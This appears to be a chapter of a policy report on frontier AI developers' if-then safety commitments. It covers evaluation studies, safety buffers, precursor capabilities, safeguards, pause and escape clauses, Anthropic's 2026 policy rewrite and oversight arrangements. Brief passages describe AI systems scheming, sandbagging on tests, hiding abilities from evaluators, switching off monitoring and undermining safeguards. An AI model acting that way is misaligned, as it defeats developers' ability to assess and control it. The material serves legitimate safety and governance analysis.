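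A limit evaluation also helps people design tests that are easier to run. They can use any test if they can show that a model must pass it to pass the limit evaluation. For example, if a good adviser must be able to spot contamination in a photograph, a model that never spots it will also fail the laboratory trial, so nobody needs to run the trial yet.

The persuasion test could be cheap and quick, and researchers can partly automate the tests of a model's ability to do AI research. The weapons tests need laboratories, volunteers and months of work, although developers have tried harder to define the danger from weapons than any other. Two published studies show what such tests can find.

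### OpenAI's written test of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a written test that its designers hoped could become a "tripwire" signalling the need for caution and further testing. They used "tripwire" in its older sense, to mean the detector rather than the capability being detected. An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.

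OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

Every participant completed five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks. An expert who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers out of ten, and a second expert checked the scores.

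With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness, while the students' scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they could easily have been due to chance. OpenAI had also chosen a score of eight out of ten as a sign of greater concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with the model than without it, but this difference wasn't significant either. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes with or without the model.

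OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the results. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. A moderate benefit might therefore have gone unnoticed, so the study can't support the words "at most".

The design also limits what any result could have shown about a tripwire. Participants wrote instructions and built nothing, so a high score would show only that they could find and organise information. GPT-4 had no web browsing or data analysis tools, and nobody knew how much more dangerous a person becomes when their score rises from six to seven. OpenAI acknowledged these limits and called for research on how large an effect would matter. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figures are of historical interest, but that question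 remains open.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The closest published study to the ideal experiment for biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which was run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges.

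Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

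The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55.3 per cent succeeded. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. From all five tasks together, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

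The transcripts help explain the gap between models' ability to beat experts on question sets and their ability to help novices in the lab. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the assembly task they often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors a novice can't easily recognise. People who used the models more did not do better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. This supports Karnofsky's warning about easy tests, because Hong and colleagues had chosen these models for their high scores on biology questions.

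The trial provides less evidence about whether the models had crossed a tripwire. Karnofsky's example figure was a success rate above 10 per cent with the model. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 per cent, which includes rates above and below that figure. The evidence about the size of the gain is even weaker. The invented model that raised novices' success from 4 to 9 per cent would have made them 2.25 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues can't exclude an effect of that size, because the plausible range for their main result is 0.24 to 2.62 times.

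When the researchers chose the size of the trial, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of people would finish without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. A panel of forecasters expected 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Because fewer people finished than the researchers had assumed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 9 per cent.

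The tasks were also easier than a terrorist's would be in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and supplied materials, worked on a simplified version of DNA assembly, and did not have to combine the steps into one process. But they had 156 hours each, while someone working full-time for the six months in Karnofsky's example would have about a thousand, and they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case, especially since newer models and specialised tools have appeared. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the statistical plan was on record before anyone knew which participants had used AI.

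The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to make a virus in eight weeks, but it can't show that the models had no effect on the risk.

### The sixfold buffer

Trials like this take months, and a model may gain new abilities in that time. A developer therefore has to decide how often to test and how far below the danger point a result should trigger action. Of the three early developers, only Anthropic gave a number for that distance. Google DeepMind promised an "adequate safety buffer" without giving its size.

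In its 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic said it would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would trigger when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which the company expected the dangerous capability.

Let F be that feared level. The worst case is a model that is just under the trigger, F/6, when the developer tests it. It narrowly fails the test, so training continues, and the next test comes when effective compute has grown fourfold:

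4 × F/6 = 4F/6, or about two-thirds of F.

The test now triggers, and the model is still below the feared level, F. With an eightfold interval, the next test would come at 8F/6, a third beyond the feared level, which is too late. In general, the interval between tests must be smaller than the buffer. OpenAI promised in 2023 to test at every doubling, so with the same sixfold buffer its test would have triggered at a third of F.

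Anthropic's interval leaves a further factor of 1.5 between the latest possible trigger and F. This allowed training to continue while evaluators worked, which can be slow if they have to retrain the model to bring out its abilities. If a training run adds computing power at a steady rate and takes 100 days to reach the test at two-thirds of F, the evaluators would have 50 days to finish before it reaches F.

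The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that capability follows effective compute. Anthropic had to know roughly how much effective compute a dangerous model would need, and what a model with a sixth as much could do, to place the trigger correctly. Nobody had built the dangerous model, so both were guesses. Tools and better prompting can also improve a model after training. Anthropic allowed for some of this by counting a model as ASL-3 if it could reach the dangerous capability with further work costing less than 1 per cent of its training. But if cheap improvements were worth a doubling of effective compute, the model caught at two-thirds of F would in practice be a third past F.

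*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways a buffer can fail. The buffer is meant to work because an easier "precursor" ability appears well before the dangerous one, and the developer detects it in time. But the gap may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous ability arrives between two tests. Or the same advance may produce both abilities at once, leaving no warning. More frequent tests would help only with the first problem.

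The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy still required regular assessments, according to AGORA's summary, but Barnett and Thiergart observe that it relies on a safety buffer only implicitly. By July 2026 the policy also provided for outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic gained more room to judge what its tests meant, but the policy no longer had a margin that readers could check with simple arithmetic.

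### Precursory capabilities

Another way to get earlier warning is to break the dangerous capability into parts and watch for each of them. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines these parts as "but for" skills, without which an action would be impossible. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, works through the example of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims.

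*Precursory Capabilities* sums up two papers. One of them, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), illustrates precursory capabilities with the theft of a vault's contents. A thief might have to find the vault, get past the guards and open the door, and each ability brings the theft closer. The paper arranges such skills on a scale that ends at the dangerous capability, so that a developer can see how many steps remain. It proposes that developers tell government AI safety institutes about each skill as soon as they find it, before releasing the model. The institutes would then warn one another, and would handle the information more strictly the closer the skill was to the dangerous capability.

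*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) recommends building the same skills into company policies. Standards bodies would draw up a common list that every policy could refer to, and the Frontier Model Forum might start that work. A policy could then attach a response to each step, instead of waiting for a model to reach one large, vaguely worded threshold.

This resembles the diagram of milestones that Cremer and Whittlestone drew in 2020, but it is about particular models and is meant for people with duties to carry out. It would help with the buffer, because evaluators could look for a missing skill directly instead of converting capability into computing power. People should also agree more easily on small skills than on what "significantly help" means.

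The weak point is the word "impossible". A thief who can bribe the guard to bring out the contents doesn't need to open the door, so being unable to pick locks doesn't make a model safer. An AI system may reach a dangerous result by a route that no expert listed. The steps measured by Hong and colleagues suggest the opposite problem. People with AI got further at almost every step, but no more of them completed the whole sequence than people without it. Someone watching the steps would have raised an alarm, unlike someone watching only the final result. So few people finished that it is hard to say who would have been right.

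Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general precursors. For example, it would rather fund a test of cyberattacks than one of ordinary programming. This preference is compatible with using precursors to prompt harder tests, but it conflicts with letting a precursor alone trigger costly safeguards, because many precursors are skills that customers want.

### Can a test show what a model cannot do?

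Barnett and Thiergart make a broader objection, which applies to tests for both precursors and dangerous capabilities. These tests set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because a model that fails with the methods evaluators tried might succeed with others.

Their best example is a set of computer security problems called CyberSecEval 2. When its designers tested GPT-4 Turbo, the model exploited 5 per cent of one class of software flaw. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better tools and methods without retraining it. It exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt, and all of them when allowed several. If a developer had set a trigger at 50 per cent, the first result would have put the model at a tenth of that level, and the better tools and methods would have used up the buffer without any increase in computing power.

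How well evaluators need to bring out a capability depends on who might use it. For misuse, they need only do it better than the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially if evaluators can retrain the model and attackers can't. That advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights, so a test's reliability depends partly on security. Evaluators may also never match the skill of a large state's hackers.

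They consider the problem much worse if the danger comes from the AI system itself. A system with aims of its own might use abilities that its testers never found, or deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging). Training the model to do its best on the task can counter this if people have examples of good performance to train on, but they have none for an attack that no human has thought of. Testing may also come too late, since such a system could do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

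Supporters of if-then commitments already accept that tests can't set an upper bound on a model's abilities. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound" what a model can do, and Karnofsky also concedes the point. Shevlane and colleagues had called testing necessary but not sufficient. The disagreement is over what to do about it. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests should not be the only trigger for precautions or the main basis for policy. They also want red lines set much more conservatively than would be needed if tests were reliable, and a halt to development when a test triggers, until the developer can make a principled case for safety.

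Their argument is strongest for AI systems that might deceive their testers, and weaker for misuse by novices than the jump from 5 to 100 per cent suggests. The first team had done a poor job of getting results from the model, as a second team discovered. Repeated failure by many skilled teams would be better evidence that a model lacks a capability than one team's failure, though not proof. Evaluators can't know when they have searched enough, but an attacker with fewer resources will usually give up before they do.

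### Acting without proof

The two best-known triggers so far fired because tests no longer gave enough reassurance. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out the way it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. It called this a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

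The invented figures show how a test that can't prove danger can still be good enough for deciding whether safeguards are worth having. If a model passes the question set, its developer should put the chance of the dangerous capability at 15 per cent, so the model probably lacks it. But suppose that, if the model does have the capability, the safeguards would prevent damage worth 20 times their cost. They are then worth having at any chance above 5 per cent. That justifies them after a pass, but not after a failure, when the chance is only 1.4 per cent.

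Waiting for better evidence would also have taken a long time. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 4 among its models, began about a month after that model's release. The results came out the following February, nine months after Anthropic had to decide, and were still inconclusive. A developer that insisted on a limit evaluation before adding extra protection would have sold the model without it in the meantime.

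However, acting on doubt has the drawback that the "if" then depends on how good the developer's tests are. Harder tests can justifiably reassure a developer for longer, because a model may pass a quiz but fail in the laboratory. Careless testing can also reassure a developer for longer, because a model will fail if its testers use it badly, and outsiders may not be able to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

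Both companies could also release their products once the safeguards were in place. It is easier to treat a possible danger as real when that means adding filters and improving security than when it means withholding the product.

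## The response: safeguards, delay and escape clauses

When a developer decides to treat a model as dangerous, it has to do what it promised in the "then" part of its commitment. In Karnofsky's September 2024 example, it must stop customers from getting help with a weapon and stop thieves from copying the model weights. If it can't do both, it has to wait. Most of the dispute since 2023 has been about this delay, which matters only because the two safeguards are so hard to build.

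### Preventing misuse

Karnofsky left developers to choose how to prevent misuse and described three methods. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, use another AI system to monitor conversations and report suspicious ones, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model.

Removing the knowledge is difficult, though it sounds like the most thorough option. A developer would have to find all the relevant data before training, and a model trained without that data might be worse at chemistry and biology in general. If the developer missed something, it would have to repeat a long and expensive training run. Methods for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject were not yet well established in 2024.

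Karnofsky recommended judging the defences by red teaming, in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to get dangerous answers out of the model and approves the defences only if it can't. As with capability tests, careless work makes a favourable result more likely, because a careless team could miss weaknesses that a careful one would find.

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers that check users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It credits its own policy with pushing it to develop them. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on that policy, says the job involved many people. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and made sure that partners offering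 the model ran the same filters. He doubts that Anthropic would have managed this without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort. His is an insider's account, but it is specific and some of the best evidence so far that a conditional promise can change what a company does.

### Protecting the weights

It is harder to say when security is strong enough, because one weak point can undo the rest. Karnofsky suggested starting from guidelines by RAND, an American research institute, that rank security by the attackers it can withstand. Level 3 protects against most malicious outsiders and insiders, Level 4 against the standard operations of the leading cyber organisations, and Level 5 against their top-priority operations.

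Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which helps because model weights are very large. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and a thief can send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm. The theft would take about 23 days, and the security team would have that long to notice it.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's policy has had a mixed effect on security. Staff were unsure what the ASL-3 security standard required. One reading was achievable but not very ambitious, and another was ambitious but, in his opinion, not reasonably achievable. A company can follow its policy exactly and still have this problem, because there is no agreed way to measure "unlikely to be able to steal".

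Security is also a heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. Painter told an audience in February 2025 that companies often asked METR whether the proposed levels were commercially viable. One person had told him that a developer with about 30 staff might have to stop all its research and put the whole team on security.

Money may not be enough to reach Level 5, the top of the scale. RAND describes it as "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from the national security community. A developer that promises Level 5 security for some future capability has in effect promised to stop when it reaches that capability.

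### Matching safeguards to thresholds

Outsiders can check a commitment more easily if the developer states in advance which safeguards go with which capability. Under its 2023 rule, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk score stayed at "high" after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose score stayed at "critical". It also had to protect the weights of models with "high" capabilities.

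Anthropic specified security and deployment safeguards for ASL-3 but left ASL-4 largely undefined. Google DeepMind put off pairing its thresholds with safeguards until a later version of its framework.

Google DeepMind's looser arrangement has some merit, because the right safeguard can depend on who will use a model and how. But it gives outsiders little to check. If Google DeepMind had found a model at its biological threshold in 2024, it could have judged the weakest security on its list appropriate and still followed its framework.

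OpenAI's 2025 framework requires different safeguards for different dangers. A model with High biological capability needs strong security and, before outsiders can use it, protection against misuse. A model with High cyber capability needs both of these and, before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, safeguards against its own misbehaviour, since a model skilled at hacking might switch off the monitoring. A model with High self-improvement capability needs only strong security.

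OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it is still developing such a model, so specifying them on paper would not be enough for work to resume.

### What has to wait

Early versions of the delay clause differ on whether a developer must stop selling a model, using it internally, training it further, or keeping it at all. In METR's bioweapons example, a developer that finds it can't protect the model's weights may keep the model but must not build more of that kind until its security improves. Karnofsky's stricter rule forbids even storing such a model. Taken literally, it would require a company that discovered the capability after training to delete the model. He expected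 companies to avoid this by pausing earlier, when the first warning signs appeared.

Under Google DeepMind's 2024 clause, if a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The aim was still to keep models from reaching a dangerous capability without safeguards. But a company that can respond to a worrying test result by running another test may never have to stop, and Karnofsky later proposed limit evaluations partly to prevent this.

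A deadline makes a delay clause harder to avoid. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that are still some way behind the leaders, gives a developer four weeks from the start of its evaluation to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it can't, it halts frontier development and doesn't deploy the model until it can. The template also requires a committee and an outside organisation to approve the developer's argument for safety before the developer trains a leading model further. METR warns that these measures may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

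Painter believes that a delay clause is useful even if nobody ever invokes it. A company's leaders may otherwise see security and safety as good for public relations but unrelated to the products the company needs to survive. The clause makes them realise that unfinished security work could delay the next model, so they hire more people to do it.

### "Pauses done right"

When the first policies appeared in September 2023, some people concerned about AI risk were already calling for an immediate halt. To them, a promise to pause later looked like permission to continue. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) argued that they should support the policies instead. Evan Hubinger, then a research scientist at Anthropic, disclosed that he had helped draft its policy.

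He argued that people who want a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and can ask companies to write that condition into their policies. If no condition would satisfy them, they want a permanent stop, which he sympathised with but thought unrealistic for the time being. A scaling policy gave companies and governments something definite to adopt, which a call to "pause" did not.

Under his plan, companies would first promise to stop at certain capabilities and resume only after meeting safety targets. Governments would then turn the promises into law, which they do well when most companies already comply and a few do not. Once models became capable of seizing power, developers would have to show that they understood the models' inner workings. If they couldn't, they would have to stop scaling and put their resources into interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

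Hubinger also thought promises about future models were easier to get, because companies and governments give up future value more readily than present value. This is true, but it doesn't show they will keep the promises. By the time a promise takes effect, the future value has become present value, and the company faces the sacrifice it was unwilling to make at the start.

Two long replies beneath his post raised other doubts. One critic said a good policy would name the tests, the scores that trigger a stop and the safeguards required afterwards, but that the actual policies amounted to a request for trust, especially on ASL-4. The critic also objected that METR had placed supporters of a moratorium at one extreme of the debate. Respected organisations made a moratorium less likely by calling it unrealistic, the critic argued, because its chances depended partly on what they said about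 it.

The other critic feared that safety advocates would put something in place hoping it implied a later pause, and that the companies would interpret it differently when the time came. This critic also objected to the word "scaling" because it implies that scaling will continue, just as "responsible fishing policy" implies that people will go on fishing. The most useful suggestion was that each company should write two policies, one for what it would do alone and a stricter one for what it would do if others agreed to do the same, and that a company whose two policies were identical had made a mistake.

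METR responded to this kind of criticism on 26 October 2023, a month after publishing its page, by adding that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future", and that its staff disagreed about pauses. The correction made METR's position clear, but Hubinger and his critics could still only guess whether a company would really stop when its own condition was met.

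### If careless rivals rush ahead

METR had already written that the policies could also fail, or even increase the risk, if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. Karnofsky thought most ways of reducing AI risk had this problem. He saw better security as part of the answer, because a rival can also catch up by stealing a careful company's model weights.

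METR's other answer was to write an exception into the policy that would let a developer keep scaling in some scenarios. The developer would have to believe that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high, and to have exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe, and work with governments on immediate limits for everyone.

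The most important part of the exception is the duty to admit danger. A company has good commercial reasons not to announce that its product might cause a catastrophe, so it is unlikely to use the exception lightly. If it does use the exception, a government gets a warning that it might not have believed from a campaigner.

Other exceptions have been looser. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI in 2026, Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened its exception between the first and second versions of its policy. OpenAI added an exception in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics of its new framework objected to that exception in particular. The table compares the conditions.

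| Text | When the developer may carry on | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | It believes that others' scaling is unacceptably risky and has exhausted other ways to prevent it | Admit that its own scaling is no longer safe, and work with governments on limits for everyone |
| Anthropic, first version | An "extreme emergency", for example a reckless bad actor who is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | The emergency is itself the main limit |
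| Karnofsky, 2024 | Someone who doesn't follow the commitments is close to building more capable models | Nothing in his short wording, but he refers readers to METR's |
| Anthropic, second version | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own, and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the American government |
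| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective |

Anthropic's first exception was for something like a war, while its second could apply to an ordinary competitor. OpenAI's exception does not require the company to admit that its own systems are dangerous, but it is stricter in that the rival must already have released something. By contrast, a company that only has to believe a rival is "about to" pass a threshold can invoke its exception based on a forecast.

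The second Anthropic clause and OpenAI's also rely on marginal risk, which is the danger that one more model adds to a world that already has others like it. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 1 per cent if no developer releases an unprotected model, 5 per cent if one does, 5.5 per cent if two do, and 5.8 per cent if three do. A developer that expects a rival to go first can honestly say that its own release would add at most half a percentage point. If all three expect this of one another, all three release, and the risk rises to 5.8 per cent although each company may have preferred 1 per cent.

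Painter thought in early 2025 that developers were "quite likely" to feel this pressure to break their own red lines. He wanted the exceptions spelled out, including what would count as asking for state intervention and how precisely a company must explain the danger to the public. When a representative of the British government asked what to expect a company to request, Painter mentioned legislation or emergency action but had no particular proposal. He most wanted to prevent companies from pretending to manage a risk they no longer managed. If several of them instead said openly that they were crossing lines they wished everyone had to respect, governments might know how to help.

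He also recalled, though he wasn't sure of the wording, that Google's latest framework made its measures depend on whether other developers took the same measures. He thought it was good for a company to say so.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed this language and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved Level 4 security, which would protect model weights from state-backed thieves, to the industry recommendations.

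Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could not make a strong case when it was unsure whether its models had crossed one. The American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

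Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to recognise danger. If the company declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would face very expensive safeguards or a pause, so its staff had an incentive to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that the prospect of such consequences was harming the company's assessment of risk. Any developer that interprets the evidence itself has a similar incentive to read it generously, and the incentive grows with how much the developer must give up when the "if" comes true.

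The impossibility of having the safeguards ready in time is a weaker reason for dropping the promise. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders expected a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within about two years, and he saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without slowing drastically or pausing, potentially for years. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that the higher levels might need research breakthroughs, and METR had suggested an indefinite pause for exactly that situation. Anyone who took the promise seriously expected it to be hard to keep at that point. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic no longer expected others to join in.

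The disagreement is therefore about whether a pause by one company would help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models. Karnofsky thinks that a lone pause in the current political climate would make the company look deluded and encourage its competitors. He adds that a company leading the race is more credible when it proposes a draw than one that has fallen behind. Williams and Freund argue, however, that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptably high and then releasing the model would not get the same reaction.

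No leading developer has tried a long pause, so neither side has much evidence. Karnofsky believes that a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, but has very low confidence that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a commitment. His doubt directly challenges if-then commitments, whose purpose is to define such circumstances in advance.

Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on other companies. It will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for models that meet its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For models that might sabotage its work, it will describe their capabilities and how it monitors them. When AI greatly speeds up its own research, it will pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are public targets that it doesn't regard as hard commitments. It will also publish reports every three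 to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. If a competitor has more effective safeguards at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used its exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that the extra risk was small even when it wasn't. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise and explain why. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so in their view the public lost little.

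Williams and Freund's argument for honesty is convincing up to a point, but they treat Anthropic's unwillingness to pause as fixed, when the company chose between the first option and the third. Elsewhere they do hold Anthropic to its own logic, arguing that if the trouble is that no company can act alone, it should push harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports and the roadmap. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

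In 2023, the second critic advised Hubinger to separate what a company would do alone from what it would do with others. Version 3.0 does this, though few people who asked for a pause that year would consider it a success.

### Had anyone promised to pause alone?

The harshest responses were about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued on 1 April 2026 that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. He thought it better to admit the change before the promise took effect than to break the promise once it did, but that someone who breaks a promise for good reasons still has to answer for making it.

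He collected evidence of what Anthropic's employees had said. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the commitment from the policy's second page. Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He says they used this to answer people who asked why they worked there.

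Hubinger has since maintained that he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, and that he never claimed Anthropic wouldn't change them. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks the new policy is an improvement, but that Anthropic and many of its staff, including him, made the earlier policy seem much more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they should have. Thomas also said that staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it.

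Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a central aim. He and METR wanted to get companies to work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that regulators might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He wishes the original policy had not so strongly suggested a promise to pause unilaterally. Critics quoted his own standard sentence from 2024: "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". They found it strange to read this as a promise to delay only if everyone else did. He replied that his earlier writing had described these commitments as a route to regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses.

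Karnofsky's 2024 paper supports much of what he says about himself. It includes an escape clause and warns against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities". But it presents the clause as something a commitment can contain. A commitment with no escape clause, or a narrow one, is a promise to act alone, and a reader who knew only the standard sentence would take a commitment to be such a promise.

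The critics are right about Anthropic's first policy. Its exception was for an extreme emergency, and a competitor with ordinary commercial ambitions would not have qualified. The second version was already conditional on what rivals did, but Williams and Freund point out that this condition was in a footnote, that many people still believed the promise was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. So by early 2026 the promise was weaker than many people believed, but stronger than what replaced it. Under the second version, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if a rival was at a threshold or close to it. thezvi complains that Anthropic is now willing to reach a threshold first.

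Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so it could rewrite the promise without breaking the policy's rules. Habryka argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing under a condition if it can remove that condition at any time. Karnofsky replied that the revision took him a year of difficult work, so the company was far from able to revise the policy "anytime". That effort shows that the promise constrained the company somewhat, but not enough to make the company keep it once its leaders stopped believing in it.

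The main penalty for breaking such a promise is that people get angry. Thezvi accuses Karnofsky of using that anger as another reason to stop making promises, even though the prospect of anger gave the promises their force. Thezvi now prefers to call the remaining commitments "intentions". He has also promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. Hubinger has said people should put less weight on the hope he expressed in 2023, because it depended on governments turning the policies into law.

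### Incidents as triggers

All these delay clauses depend on what a model can do. METR was finding it harder to design tasks that would show what a model could not do, so a condition that relied on such tests might stop working. Painter suggested in his 2025 talk that some conditions might have to depend instead on factors such as how much a company uses AI in its own research, or reports of incidents.

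An incident is useful as a trigger because nobody has to forecast it and it is hard to explain away. But it may come too late, because the first incident could be the catastrophe that the commitment is meant to prevent. Incidents therefore work better as an addition to capability thresholds than as a replacement.

If-then commitments could also cover a danger that capability thresholds miss. A model below a threshold can still do harm if it ignores its instructions and its developer can't contain it. OpenAI's 2025 framework deals with part of this problem. If OpenAI finds that a model is able and inclined to undermine the safeguards placed on it, the company must show that those safeguards hold up anyway. But this rule applies only to models that already have High or Critical capabilities in a tracked area, so a less capable model that behaved the same way would not trigger it.

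## Who checks and who enforces

A company that writes its own if-then commitment also runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The people who first proposed such commitments saw this problem and wanted outsiders involved.

METR asked developers to explain how the people most concerned could verify that a policy was working, or at least "notice if it isn't". Noticing is a lower standard, since an employee who couldn't judge a promised report could still see that it never appeared. METR left each developer to design these arrangements and its own safeguards against rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

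Bengio and colleagues asked for independent scrutiny of the commitments that companies could not refuse. Regulators would require developers to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development, and to let them examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. Regulators would also protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. Bengio and colleagues thought it was not enough for companies to report their own loosely specified tests shortly before release.

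### Checks inside the company

The first policies relied mostly on each company's own board. In 2023 Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would report every quarter, including on any failures, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The board would approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic would publish each change before acting on it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Otherwise, a board might hesitate to order one.

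OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set up a Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leaders, to review monthly risk reports and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone he chose, made the decisions and could do so without consulting the group. The board could reverse these decisions. A month before the framework was published, the board had dismissed the chief executive and reinstated him within a week, so its power to overrule him was real but not very secure.

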